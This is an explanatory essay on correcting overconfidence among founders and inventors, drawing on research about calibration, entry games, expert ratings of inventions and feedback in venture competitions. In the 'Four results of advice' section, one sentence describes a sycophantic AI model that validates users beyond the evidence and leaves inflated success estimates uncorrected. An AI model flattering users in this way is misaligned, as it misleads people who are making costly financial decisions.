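# Can AI assistants correct overconfidence in entrepreneurs and other decision makers without discouraging them?

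## Overconfidence, accurate forecasts and discouragement

Overconfidence is believing more in one's abilities, prospects or knowledge than the facts justify. Psychologists and economists have studied it in students, professional forecasters, managers and investors. Founders get particular attention because they stake money and years of work on a forecast that nobody can check in advance. Attempts to correct overconfidence are called debiasing, a term for any procedure that reduces a systematic error in judgment. Some researchers pay people for accurate forecasts. Others use exercises such as the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and lists the reasons. A founder can now also ask an AI assistant for a forecast, or for criticism of her own, at almost no cost.

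Correcting overconfidence can also do harm, because a founder who learns that her odds are worse than she thought may drop a plan that was still worth carrying out, or carry it out half-heartedly. Whether a technique helps her depends on which error she was making, how large it was, and what she does once she knows about it.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Researchers long used the word "overconfidence" for several different errors. Moore and Healy reviewed the literature in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) and distinguished three.

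Overestimation is expecting one's own result to be better than it turns out to be. A café owner who forecasts $40,000 in sales for next month and then sells only $30,000 worth has overestimated. Moore and Healy also count overestimating one's chance of success, so a founder who puts her odds at 70% when they are 30% is overestimating too.

Overplacement means overestimating how one ranks against others. The café owner overplaces herself if she thinks her café is the best run in town when half of her competitors run theirs better. Believing that one is above average isn't always overplacement, since some people are above average. Moore and Healy therefore measure overplacement as the lead a person believes she has over someone else minus her actual lead.

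Overprecision is being too sure of a forecast. The owner is overprecise if she says she is 90% certain that sales will fall between $38,000 and $42,000, but over a few years of such forecasts the true figure falls inside her range only half the time. *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, by Soll, Palley and colleagues, reports that in some research people's 90% ranges contained the true value as little as 50% of the time.

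Two of these errors occur together in real firms. *Why is Entrepreneurial Overconfidence (So) Persistent?* (Yang, Gaulin and Seegert, 2022) followed nearly 1,000 small businesses in Utah for over a year. Owners who received no help overestimated their next month's revenue growth by 5%. When asked for ranges that would contain the true figure 80% of the time, the owners gave ranges that were 21 percentage points too narrow, given their actual results.

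People can make one of these errors without making the others. Moore and Healy had 82 participants at Carnegie Mellon University take 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, some easy and some very hard, and paid them for accurate predictions of their own score and another participant's. On the hard quizzes, where the average score was 0.71 out of 10, people overestimated their own score by 0.79 points but wrongly believed that they had done worse than others. On the easy quizzes, they slightly underestimated their own score but wrongly believed that they had done better than others.

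Their explanation needs no vanity. Someone who has just taken a quiz has a rough impression *y* of her score and a prior expectation *m* of what such quizzes are like, and her best estimate is a weighted average of the two:

estimate = α*m* + (1 − α)*y*, with α between 0 and 1.

The vaguer her impression, the larger α is and the more she relies on the prior. Suppose she expected to score 5 but scored 1. With α at 0.2, she estimates 1.8, which is too high. She knows less about other people, so she relies on the prior even more and guesses that they scored perhaps 3. She has both overestimated and underplaced herself. A founder in a difficult trade could do the same, expecting too much revenue while believing that her rivals will earn more than she will.

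Overprecision, by contrast, appeared on both easy and hard quizzes. People were about 90% confident in ranges that contained the true score 73% of the time. The model does not explain why. People also did not steadily get better at estimating their scores over the 18 rounds, even though they saw their real results after each one. This is a first reason to be cautious about using feedback to correct overconfidence.

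General optimism need not involve misjudging one's own skill, as when a café owner expects a warm summer because it would suit her. From here on, overoptimism means forecasts of good outcomes that are too high on average, whether or not they concern the forecaster's own ability. Heger and Papageorge (2015), in *We Should Totally Open a Restaurant*, designed an experiment to separate wishful thinking from overestimation. Their 125 subjects stated the probability of drawing white balls from a jar whose contents they could see. In one condition, subjects would earn extra money if white came up, so any rise in the stated probability reflected wishful thinking. In another, each correct answer to an IQ question added a white ball to the jar, and subjects did not learn whether they had answered correctly, so a rise reflected faith in their own performance. Another condition combined the two, as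 starting a business does.

Subjects who shifted upwards for one reason tended to shift upwards for the other. When Heger and Papageorge classified people by their beliefs in the combined condition alone, as a researcher surveying founders has to, they misclassified 29% of the observations, labelling some people overconfident in their performance who were not and missing others who were. In the simplest comparison, the extra money alone did not change the average belief, but it did once the analysis controlled for the order of the tasks and the make-up of the jars. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that individuals differ in wishful thinking than that people are generally prone to it. Still, evidence about a founder's skill will do little to help a founder whose mistake is about the size of the market.

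### Calibration

If a founder gives her venture a 70% chance of success and it fails, that doesn't show her forecast was wrong, because a 70% forecast allows for failure three times in ten. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) make the same point in *Calibration of Probabilities*, but add that if someone gives a probability of 0.7 to 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 turn out true, something is wrong with the judge. That person is poorly calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities don't match how often the events happen. When a calibrated person gives many things an 80% chance, 80% of them come true in the long run. If only 70% do, the person is overconfident, and if 95% do, the person is underconfident.

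To measure how well stated probabilities match outcomes, researchers collect many forecasts, group those with similar probabilities (60 to 69%, for example), and plot the share of each group that came true against the stated probability. In the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, weather forecasters did well on this test, but most other people did poorly.

Experience alone does not prevent overconfidence. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reported on an analysis of 16,559 economic forecasts made since 1968 by trained people who received regular feedback. On average, they had 53% confidence in their forecasts but were right 23% of the time. When they said they were completely certain, they were right about two times in three. A summary of the same research in Psychology & Psychiatry Journal, *Study Results from University of California Berkeley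 Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024), adds that the forecasts had little optimistic bias. Because these economists were far too confident but not too optimistic, a remedy that only lowered their forecasts would have made the forecasts worse.

Calibration has a limit that matters for advice. Suppose 30% of new ventures of some type succeed, and an adviser says "30%" to every founder who asks. The adviser is perfectly calibrated and cannot tell one venture from another. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, brings this out. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. Lichtenstein and colleagues set out a way of splitting it, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy devised:

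Brier score = *c*(1 − *c*) + average of (*r* − *c*ₜ)² − average of (*c*ₜ − *c*)²

Here *c* is the overall share of events that happen, *r* is a stated probability, and *c*ₜ is the share that happen among the cases given that probability. The first term measures how uncertain the events are. The middle term measures miscalibration. The last term, resolution, lowers the score and measures how well the forecaster separates likely cases from unlikely ones. For the adviser who always says 30%, miscalibration and resolution are both zero.

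### Bias and noise

Forecast error consists of bias, which is error in one direction, and noise, which is scatter. One manager might forecast sales $10,000 too high in each of four months, while another forecasts $10,000 too high in two months and $10,000 too low in the other two. Their average squared errors are identical, but subtracting $10,000 from every forecast would correct the first manager's forecasts and not help the second's. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman said in an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. He suspected that noise is often the larger of the two.

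But some variation in forecasts is information rather than noise. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin. The chance of two heads is 25%. A forecaster who sees the first toss will say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. This variation is information because it moves with the outcome. A forecaster who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one will vary just as much, but that variation is noise. A forecaster who believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time and sees neither toss will always say 36%, which is bias. Nobody can reliably separate the three from a single event, so researchers need many forecasts, but a founder usually has one venture.

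Satopää and colleagues analyzed four years of forecasting tournaments on world events, sponsored by US intelligence agencies. Training, teamwork and identifying the best forecasters each improved accuracy, and in all three cases most of the improvement came from less noise. This was true even of training designed to reduce bias. If a technique makes business forecasts more accurate in a later experiment, it may therefore have reduced noise without making the forecasts any less optimistic.

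### Why a high failure rate proves little

In a survey of about 3,000 entrepreneurs described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Kryptonite of Smart Decisions?*, 81% put their chance of success at 70% or more, and a third put it at 100%. *Effect of the different forms of overconfidence on venture creation* compares these answers with US government figures showing that about half of new businesses survive for five years. The comparison is rough because survival is not the same as success and the two sources cover different businesses. Even so, it is hard to believe that so many founders had such good odds.

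But an entrepreneur can overestimate the chance of success and still be right to go ahead, because the decision depends on the size of the payoff as well as its probability. If a hundred ventures cost $1 million each, and ninety-nine lose everything while one returns $200 million, an investor who backs them all doubles her money despite a 99% failure rate. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) describes new ventures as unlikely to succeed, with extremely lopsided returns and odds that nobody can know until someone has invested. *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) likewise says that most new ventures fail completely and a few become extremely successful.

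Founders can also stop partway. Manso (2016), in *Experimentation and the Returns to Entrepreneurship*, argues that earlier estimates made entrepreneurship look worse than it is because they left out the value of being able to try an idea and abandon it. None of this shows that founders as a group choose well. An individual founder cannot spread her savings over a hundred ventures, and judging whether the payoffs are large enough requires data on returns, such as those to Canadian inventions, rather than a count of failures.

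### One venture, worked through

A venture costs $100,000. If it succeeds it pays $300,000, and if it fails it pays nothing. Going ahead breaks even when the probability of success times 300,000 equals 100,000, which is at one chance in three. (This leaves aside the wage the founder gives up and how badly she would take the loss.)

The founder believes that her chance of success is 70%, which would make the venture worth $110,000 on average after costs. Comparable ventures succeed 30% of the time (the base rate), and at that chance the venture loses $10,000 on average. This example assumes that the 30% is sound, although choosing which ventures count as comparable (the reference class) is a problem in itself.

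She does know things about her venture that the base rate leaves out. Say she has a dozen signed orders. What matters is how much more often ventures that go on to succeed have such orders at this stage than ventures that go on to fail. If the answer is twice as often, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

odds of success = (30 ÷ 70) × 2 = 6 to 7, or a probability of 6 ÷ 13, about 46%.

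That is 24 points below what she believed, but it is still well above one in three, and the venture is still worth about $38,000 on average, so she should go ahead. The correction has removed most of her excess confidence without changing her decision, though she might reasonably borrow less against her house now that failure looks more likely than success.

If instead the orders come from friends, who would have signed for any business she started, failing ventures have such orders just as often as successful ones. The multiplier is 1, her chance stays at 30%, and she should stop. She would need a multiplier of only about 1.17 to break even, whereas her original estimate of 70% requires about 5.4, so she can badly overestimate the strength of her evidence and still have enough to go ahead. In that case, an adviser that quotes the base rate and ignores the orders would give her the wrong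 answer. An adviser that accepts her valuation of the orders would also get her chance wrong, though she would still make the right decision.

Even the venture at 30% may be worth starting if she can test it cheaply. Suppose the first $20,000 of the cost pays for a trial that shows for certain whether the business will work. She then has a 30% chance of going on to gain $200,000 and a 70% chance of quitting with a $20,000 loss, for an average gain of $46,000. Seventy percent of founders who followed this sensible plan would appear in the records as failures.

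### Four results of advice

Suppose 100 founders have ventures like hers, and all of them put their chance of success at 70%. Thirty of the ventures will succeed. Suppose also that 60% of the future successes and 30% of the future failures have real orders, which keeps the ratio at two to one. Then 39 founders have orders, and 18 of them will succeed (46%, as before). Of the 61 without orders, 12 will succeed (about 20%).

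| What the 100 founders hear | Brier score | What they do | Combined gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; all keep believing 70% | 0.37 | All go ahead | −$1.0 million |
| "30%", to everyone | 0.21 | All stop | $0 |
| "46%" with orders, "20%" without | 0.19 | 39 go ahead, 61 stop | +$1.5 million |

Quoting everyone the base rate produces nearly all of the improvement in accuracy but none of the $1.5 million. All of that money comes from distinguishing between ventures, which barely changes the Brier score.

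Advice to one of these founders can have four outcomes. A bad venture may stop, which on these numbers saves about $41,000 on average. A good one may stop, which forgoes about $38,000. A bad one may continue, because the founder ignored the advice or because the adviser agreed with her. A sycophantic assistant, one that tends to validate its user beyond what the evidence supports, would leave the estimates of all 61 founders without orders at 70%. Or a good venture may continue with a better plan, such as a smaller loan, a cheaper first trial or a second supplier.

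"Good" and "bad" here describe a venture's prospects according to the best available forecast. Twenty-one of the 39 good ventures will fail, and 12 of the 61 bad ones would have succeeded. A founder who stopped may therefore have received good advice even if someone else later gets rich from the same idea.

Discouragement occurs when a founder quits a good venture, or cuts her effort by more than the corrected forecast justifies. The advice has worked if a founder without orders closes down or cuts her hours on a product that nobody wants. But suppose a founder with orders is told that her chance of success is 46%, loses heart, and works so much less that it falls to 30%. An accurate forecast has then turned a worthwhile venture into one expected to lose money. How often this happens depends on how much optimism adds to effort and performance, and people disagree about that.

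### Forecasts, choices and results

An experiment on debiasing can measure forecasts, choices and results. Forecasts include people's predicted sales, the odds they state and the width of the ranges they give. Choices are what they then do, such as entering a market, investing, hiring, changing the plan or quitting. Results are the profit, revenue or survival that follow.

Forecasts are the easiest measure to collect, but also the easiest to misread. A founder may report a lower number because the experimenter clearly wants one, yet keep planning for the higher one. She may also believe the lower number, such as 46%, and be right to change nothing. A change in choices is stronger evidence, but a fall in the number of people going ahead is an improvement only if the ventures they gave up were mostly bad ones, and in many experiments researchers can't tell whether they were.

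Results come closest to what a founder cares about, but they are the hardest to measure because luck affects them so much. Among the 39 founders with orders, chance alone would commonly raise or lower the number of successes by about three. Each success is worth $300,000, so the same advice could easily produce a gain of $600,000 or $2.4 million instead of the expected $1.5 million.

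## Entry games and the Canadian inventors advised to stop

In a laboratory, researchers can set the odds and payoffs of a market themselves, so they can tell when too many people have entered it. Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, had groups of players decide, without consulting one another, whether to enter a market with room for a fixed number of firms. If there was room for four, the four highest-ranked entrants shared $50, with more going to the higher ranks. Every other entrant lost $10, and players who stayed out neither gained nor lost. With *E* entrants and room for *c*, the entrants' combined profit was:

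industry profit = $50 − $10 × (*E* − *c*)

Nine entrants in a market for four would therefore earn nothing between them, and a tenth would put the group at a loss.

The ranks were decided by a random draw in some rounds and by a test of skill in others, such as a trivia quiz, which the players took after deciding whether to enter. The payoffs were the same in both, so a taste for risk should have affected both equally. Yet more players entered when skill decided the ranks, and industry profit was lower. The difference was largest in groups whose members had volunteered knowing that skill would count. These players faced rivals who also thought they were good at trivia, and they do not seem to have allowed for this. Camerer and Lovallo called this mistake reference group neglect.

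Players also forecast how many others would enter. Many entered even when they forecast so many entrants that the average one would lose money. They had noticed the competition and expected to beat it, which is overplacement. In later entry games, players crowded into easy contests and stayed out of difficult ones, as one would expect from Moore and Healy's quiz results. Overplacement may therefore cause more excess entry among cafés than among medical device makers.

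Grieco and Hogarth argue that excess entry occurs because people like gambles with unknown odds when they feel competent in the area, and that overconfidence as such plays no role. Their experiment supported this. The two explanations are hard to separate in Camerer and Lovallo's game, because a test of skill lets players both overrate themselves and gamble on their own competence.

### Colombian entrepreneurs and a game of their own

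Zempléni and Rodríguez (2024), in *Too Much or Too Little Faith in Success*, tried to separate these motives among 437 past, present and aspiring entrepreneurs in Colombia, where only 23% of businesses survive for four years. Participants played a 15-round game in which they tried out six business sectors to find the best one, judging each by how many customers came. Before playing, they chose between a guaranteed 5,000 pesos and playing for stakes, which paid 20,000 pesos (a little over $5) if they scored above a threshold and nothing otherwise. A player needed a 25% chance of winning to break even on the stakes, and the researchers expected only 20% of players to win.

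The researchers also gave each person a preparedness score, based on business experience, progress on a business idea and financial literacy. Of the people who scored in the lower half, 81% chose to play for stakes.

That alone does not prove they were mistaken. If 80% of a group each believe they have a 25% chance and the rest believe they have none, the group's beliefs average 20%, and up to 80% of them can reasonably enter. But this calculation assumes people are indifferent to risk. Using the risk preferences participants had revealed earlier, Zempléni and Rodríguez lowered that maximum to 63.7%, while the low scorers whose preferences they had measured entered 87.8% of the time.

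In the main stage, 357 participants made the choice several times, learning something new before each later decision:

| What they learned | Effect on entry by low scorers | Effect on entry by high scorers |
|---|---|---|
| About 20% of players win | Up 6.8 percentage points (weak evidence) | No clear effect |
| Their own preparedness score, and that it predicts results | Down 7.2 points | No clear effect |
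| How much good or bad luck could change their result | No clear difference between a game with more luck and one with less | No clear difference |

Learning the average success rate should have discouraged people who liked unknown odds or thought the game was easy. Instead it seems to have encouraged some of the least prepared, who may have expected the game to be even harder. Quoting failure rates to deter founders could therefore backfire. Personal information worked better. It discouraged some low scorers, which suggests they had overrated their skill, and did not noticeably put off the better prepared.

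The evidence for this is modest. Everyone received the information in the same order, and Zempléni and Rodríguez found signs that earlier answers influenced later ones. The preparedness score was also a rough guide. It accounted for about 12% of the variation in game results among the first 80 players, so some of the people it discouraged would probably have won.

### How the Canadian program rated inventions

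The Inventor's Assistance Program, which began at the University of Waterloo in Ontario in 1976, gave personal advice about real projects. By 2000 it had evaluated more than 13,000 ideas, most of them from people working outside any company or laboratory. *Commercializing Inventions* (Cummer, 1998), an account by the head of the center that ran the program, describes household and consumer products as the largest group. Clients paid about US$185 in 1995, and the Canadian government covered roughly half the program's costs. Clients had spent an average of C$6,625 on their inventions by the time they applied.

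Åstebro and Koehler (2007) describe the procedure in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*. An analyst, typically an engineer, spent five to seven hours on each idea. The analyst read the inventor's documents, searched databases, and compared the idea with a few similar ones from the program's files, but avoided personal contact with the inventor. The analyst marked 37 factors, such as likely profit, development risk and legal protection, as very good, moderate or critically flawed. The analyst weighed these marks by judgment rather than by a formula, though a critical flaw usually meant one of the two lowest ratings. Colleagues then questioned the analyst at a meeting before the group agreed on a rating from A to E.

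Åstebro and Koehler compared the ratings with what happened to 559 ideas from 1989 to 1993 and 465 from 1994 to 2001. An idea counted as reaching the market if it earned any sales revenue.

| Rating | Reached the market, 1989–1993 | Reached the market, 1994–2001 | Median return if it reached the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: recommended for development | 71% | 0% (of 2 ideas) | +26% (A and B together) |
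| B: may go forward, but collect more data | 24% | 17% | +26% (A and B together) |
| C: go forward, returns likely modest | 20% | 21% | −13.2% |
| D: doubtful, further development not recommended | 4% | 7% | −28.5% |
| E: strongly advised to stop | 1% | 0% (of 6 ideas) | none |

If A, B and C count as predictions of success, the analysts correctly identified 45 of the 60 ideas that reached the market in the earlier period and 396 of the 499 that did not, so they were right 79% of the time. Predicting failure for every idea would have been right 89% of the time, but inventors could not have used those predictions to decide which ideas to pursue.

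The analysts were better at ranking ideas than at estimating any one idea's chance of success. Of the 148 ideas they encouraged in the earlier period, 103 never reached the market. When Åstebro and Koehler used a statistical model to convert the analysts' judgments into probabilities, the probabilities were consistently too high. Analysts rarely learned what became of the ideas they had rated, and until 1997 they had no figures on how often ideas succeeded overall.

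The 71% for A-rated ideas also comes from only 28 cases. In Cummer's earlier tabulation, which covers 1977 to 1993 and converts several older rating scales, 6 of 24 A-rated inventions had sales. The low success of D- and E-rated ideas is much better established, since it appears in both periods and in Cummer's figures.

Analysts became stricter over time, encouraging 26% of the ideas in the earlier sample and 16% in the later one. In the later sample, advising inventors of D-rated ideas to stop was nearly always right, since 93% of those ideas never reached the market. But so many ideas received a D that they still accounted for about 26 of the 40 that did.

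### What inventors did after advice to stop

Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza surveyed the program's clients for *Inventor Perseverance After Being Told to Quit* (2007). Of the inventors advised to stop, 29% kept spending money on their inventions and 51% kept spending time on them. Cummer reported similar figures from an earlier survey, in which 49% of inventors rated D and 59% of those rated E followed the advice. Inventors were thus somewhat more likely to follow firmer advice, but about four in ten of those with an E, the worst rating, carried on.

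These figures do not show how many inventors the program persuaded to stop, because some would have given up anyway and there was no comparison group that received no advice. Still, when 628 inventors in the earlier survey were asked why their ideas had never reached the market, 44% said they had followed the program's recommendation.

This also makes the program's accuracy harder to judge, because an invention that its owner abandons cannot succeed. Cummer's figures allow a rough correction. Of 657 D-rated inventions, 27 reached the market, or 4%. But only about 335 of their inventors carried on, so the success rate among those who continued was about 8%. The same calculation for C-rated inventions gives about 20%, so the rating was still informative. But an inventor with a D who meant to persist had about twice the chance that the raw figure suggested. Åstebro and Koehler examined the same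 problem and concluded that the advice itself had only a small influence on the outcomes.

In the 2007 study, optimistic inventors spent 166% more after being advised to stop than pessimistic ones did, while overconfidence in their own judgment made no difference. Adomdza's thesis on the program's clients, *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop*, likewise found that optimism affected whether inventors continued, but found no significant effect of overconfidence. Inventors were also more likely to continue if they had an illusion of control, the belief that one can influence events that are largely due to chance. Teaching these inventors to give wider ranges in their forecasts would probably not have changed what they did.

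If two inventors receive equally discouraging reports, the pessimist is more likely to stop, whether their ideas are equally weak or the analyst has underrated both. Who stops therefore depends partly on temperament, and the advice is most likely to harm a pessimist with one of the few good D-rated ideas.

Past spending also predicted further spending, and Adomdza found that inventors who had put more time into an invention were more likely to discount the advice. The usual explanation is the sunk-cost error, in which people continue to justify what they have already spent, but continuing may also be sensible. If a project needs $10,000 and the inventor has already spent $8,000, she has to risk only $2,000 more to find out whether it sells, while someone just starting would have to risk the full $10,000 for the same possible return. Either explanation would produce a correlation between past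 and later spending, so the correlation alone cannot show which is right.

Cummer reports that the center considered being much firmer with people whose ideas it rated poorly. It worried that many inventors needed to go through the process to learn, and that those who stopped might miss lessons they could use later. It had no data on whether inventors did learn this way, or on what the lessons cost them.

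### Mistake or taste for long shots

An inventor who ignores the advice may have understood the odds, just as people buy lottery tickets knowing that they will probably lose. *The Return to Independent Invention* (Åstebro, 2003) examined the returns on 1,091 inventions to see whether something similar could explain why people invent. Only 7 to 9% reached the market. Of the 75 that did, 60% lost money, while six earned returns above 1,400%. Someone who had invested in the whole collection would have earned 11.4% a year before tax, more than from a risk-free investment but less than the long-run return on high-risk securities or early-stage venture capital funds.

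So inventing was not hopeless on average, but the average depended on a few very large successes, which only about one inventor in 180 had.

The prospects were much worse for the inventors whom the program had advised to stop. About 8% of those who persisted with a D-rated invention reached the market, and at least half of those lost money, so at most about 4 in 100 could expect a profit. Carrying on was usually a financial mistake, unless many of the rare huge successes came from D-rated inventions, which seems unlikely given how well the ratings tracked returns. A- and B-rated inventions that reached the market had a median return of 26%, so their inventors had much better reason to persist.

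Returns alone cannot show whether the inventors carried on because they overestimated their chances or because they knew the odds and enjoyed a long shot. Optimists spent more, which suggests mistaken beliefs but doesn't rule out a taste for long shots as well. *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship* (Åstebro, Herz and colleagues, 2015) reviews research on attitudes to risk, overconfidence and the non-financial rewards of running a business, and concludes that none of these fully explains why people start businesses and stay in them. An adviser with better information can help an inventor who has the odds wrong, but an inventor who knows the odds and likes the gamble has no error to correct.

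Persisting also cost some inventors little money. Many more kept spending time on their inventions than kept spending money, and *Basic statistics on the success rate and profits for independent inventors* reports that their development costs were about an eighth of those in established firms. The extra time may have been worth it for the enjoyment alone.

### Low ranks in venture competitions

*Learning from Feedback* (Howell, 2021) has the comparison group that the Canadian studies lacked. Howell studied competitions in which founders present a new business to judges. The conference version covers 4,328 ventures in 87 American competitions. In 34 of the competitions, founders received a private email with their rank, overall and on criteria such as the team or the technology. In the other 53, they learned only whether they had won or lost. The competitions did not advertise in advance that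 they would share ranks, so founders who wanted feedback could not have picked the ones that did.

Low-ranked ventures are more likely to close whether or not anyone tells the founders their rank. Howell therefore looked at the losers and compared the gap in survival between the lower-ranked and higher-ranked halves in the two kinds of competition. A venture counted as surviving if it had at least one employee besides the founder in August 2016. Without feedback, lower-ranked losers were 6.2 percentage points less likely to survive than higher-ranked ones. With feedback the gap was 14.8 points, which gives:

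effect of feedback = −14.8 − (−6.2) = −8.6 percentage points

About 66% of ventures closed anyway, so this is a relative increase of about 13% in abandonment. Most of the increase came within six months. Howell did not assign feedback at random, so the result depends on the two sets of competitions being otherwise comparable. She found few relevant differences between them. One competition, the Cleantech Open, gave feedback only in 2011, and the effect there was 11 to 13 percentage points.

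The word "abandonment" can mislead here, because the method measures a gap between low-ranked and high-ranked losers. Feedback could widen that gap by persuading low-ranked founders to quit or by encouraging high-ranked ones to continue. Howell's results suggest that it did both, and that near-winners, encouraged to learn they had come close, may have responded at least as much as the weakest ventures.

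Founders also seem to have considered how reliable the ranks were, since they reacted much more strongly when there were many judges. They reacted less when the judges disagreed about a venture, even though they never saw individual judges' scores. Howell's tests suggest that judges disagreed more about riskier ventures, and it can make sense to keep a risky venture going longer to find out whether it will pay off. Founders who had already raised outside money also reacted less. Howell takes these responses as evidence against the idea that founders are too overconfident to learn, although most low-ranked founders who would have continued without the feedback still continued after receiving it.

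The ventures that closed because of feedback were probably weaker on average than those that continued. Among losers, the chance of later outside funding averaged 24% and fell by about 1.8 percentage points with each step down a ten-step ranking. The ranks predicted funding even when founders never saw them. But outcomes overlapped a good deal across ranks, so a low-ranked venture could still turn out well.

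Women may have reacted more strongly than men to negative feedback, which reduced survival by 18 points among ventures led by women and by 7 points among those led by men. The difference was not statistically significant. If it is real, and a low rank predicts how a venture will do no better for women than for men, then either some women quit too readily or some men held on too long.

Howell looked for valuable companies that feedback might have ended. None of the low-ranked ventures went public. In competitions without feedback, 3.2% of them were later acquired, compared with 2.1% in competitions with feedback. She considers this loss small because all the acquisitions appear to have been minor. By her estimate, giving ranks to the 1,603 low-ranked losers who never saw theirs would have led to 137 more closures. If feedback caused the whole difference in acquisitions, it would also have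 prevented about 18 sales. The prices are unavailable, so we can't tell whether those 18 sales were worth more than the time and money the other founders would have saved by quitting.

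## What optimism does for effort and performance

A founder who carries on after hearing bad news may still put less work into her venture. Howell's count of closures does not capture this drop in effort. If optimism makes people work harder or better, an accurate forecast that lowers their optimism also lowers their effort or performance. An adviser should weigh that loss against the money saved by stopping bad ventures.

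### Confidence as a remedy for a weak will

In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, Bénabou and Tirole (2002) argue that confidence can help people who put things off. Suppose a founder needs to spend a month calling on potential customers. To her, the effort is a loss of 40 during that month, and success would be a gain of 100 later. If her chance of success is 60%, the calls are worth 60 on average, so she wants to make them when she plans the month. But when the month arrives, she counts anything in the future at half its value. The 60 then feels like 30, which is less than the 40 of effort, so she doesn't make the calls.

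If she believes her chance is 90%, the calls seem worth 45 to her and she makes them. This leaves her 20 better off on average, even though she has the odds wrong. A founder who also believes her chance is 90%, but whose true chance is 30%, makes the calls too and loses 10 on average.

Written generally, with *c* for the cost of the effort, *V* for the value of success and β for the weight she gives the future when the time comes to act:

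she makes the effort if β × believed chance × *V* > *c*

the effort is worthwhile if true chance × *V* > *c*

(This leaves out ordinary discounting, which Bénabou and Tirole include.) With the numbers above, she works only if she believes her chance is above 80%, although the work is worthwhile above 40%. Overconfidence can therefore help a founder whose true chance is between 40% and 80%, but it harms one below 40% and makes no difference to one above 80%. If β is 1, meaning she has no problem with willpower, the two thresholds are the same and accurate information never hurts her.

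Whether an adviser should tell founders their true chances then depends on how many are in each range. If 80 of 100 founders have a 95% chance, 15 have a 60% chance and 5 have a 20% chance, and none knows which group she is in, each reasonably believes the average, 86%, and does the work. If an adviser tells each founder her own chance, the 15 with a 60% chance give up work that was worth 20 to each, while the 5 with a 20% chance avoid losing 20 each, so the founders are 200 worse off in total. If instead 5 have a 60% chance and 15 have a 20% chance, the average is 82% and all of them still do the work without the advice, but the advice leaves them 200 better off in total.

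Accurate information carries no such risk for founders who are too doubtful to try. If they all believe their chance of success is below 80%, none of them works, so accurate information can only get the most able ones started.

The argument is theoretical and assumes that people are unsure of their ability and have trouble with willpower, and that effort improves results more for people with more ability. When ability can replace effort, confidence may instead make people try less. A founder who needs one large client to stay in business may stop looking if she feels sure of getting one. Bénabou and Tirole use such cases to explain why some people deliberately play down their past successes.

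A commitment can also remedy a weak will without false confidence. The founder with a 60% chance falls 10 short of the motivation she needs to make her calls. If she promised to pay a friend 15 for skipping them, she would make them, and she could still use the accurate forecast to decide how much to borrow.

Nor is false confidence easy to maintain, because people know that they tend to forget bad news. Suppose half of all founders have a 90% chance and the other half have received bad news that puts theirs at 60%, but three out of four of those who received it have forgotten it. Among founders who remember no bad news, the share who really had none is:

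0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 57%

A founder who understands this should estimate her chance of success at about 77%, which is slightly too low to get her to work, even if her true chance is 90%. Bénabou and Tirole compare her to a child whose parents praise everything. An adviser who encourages every founder causes the same problem, because founders with good ventures can't rely on what the adviser tells them.

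Bénabou and Tirole conclude that thinking positively can help people when tasks are very hard and willpower is weak, but that people do better to be honest with themselves when tasks are only moderately hard and they procrastinate only a little.

### Tests of what optimism adds

People expect optimism to improve performance substantially. Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, compared this expectation with results on short tests. They told test-takers, at random, that they would probably do either well or badly. On an online math test, those told they would do well expected to get 68% of the answers right, while the others expected 47%. The researchers then described the experiment to other people, the observers, and asked them to predict the scores.

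| Task | Score if told to expect a good result | Score if told to expect a poor result | Observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing people's ages from photographs | 42.7% | 39.4% | 60.7% and 46.5% |
| Math test, online | 45.3% | 44.0% | 67.3% and 54.9% |
| Math test, in person at Berkeley | 54.4% | 54.0% | 75.6% and 46.7% |
| Finding Waldo in crowded pictures, out of 12 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 8.1 and 6.1 |

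None of the differences in actual scores was statistically significant. In another run of the math test, the people told to expect a poor result did better, apparently because they happened to be better at math already. A small benefit is still possible, since the online math scores are compatible with an improvement of up to about 7 percentage points, though not with the 12 that observers expected.

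Optimism did make people persist. In the Waldo task, test-takers could give up on a picture whenever they liked. The optimistic group searched for 15.0 minutes on average, 21% longer than the pessimistic group's 12.4, and found 5% more Waldos. Observers had predicted a gap of only 1.6 minutes in search time, so if anything they underestimated the effect of optimism on effort, even though they overestimated its effect on results.

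Tenney and colleagues describe an older experiment with a similar result. Feedback that raised 64 undergraduates' confidence in a verbal task led them to complete more problems but not to get more of them right.

How much this matters to a founder depends on what the extra effort achieves. Calling on twice as many customers may nearly double her sales, but another year improving a product nobody wants will earn her nothing. Tenney and colleagues accept that optimism could matter more on tasks where success depends on effort alone. Their tests were also short, which left people little chance to procrastinate, the problem that confidence solves in Bénabou and Tirole's model. Persistence might achieve more over the years it takes to build a business than it did in a quarter of an hour. It might also go too far, and Yang and colleagues estimate that overconfident owners in Utah worked too much.

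### Moderate and extreme optimists

Surveys cover longer periods of people's lives but are worse at separating cause from effect. In *Optimism and Economic Choice*, Puri and Robinson (2005) used a large American survey of household finances in which people report how long they expect to live. They measured optimism by taking each person's answer and subtracting the life expectancy in statistical tables for someone of the same age, sex, race, education and smoking habits. A woman who expects to reach 90 when the table figure is 82 has an optimism score of eight years.

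Puri and Robinson found that more optimistic people were more likely to be self-employed and worked longer hours. Self-employed people worked about 17 hours a week more than others, but this did not fully explain the optimists' longer hours.

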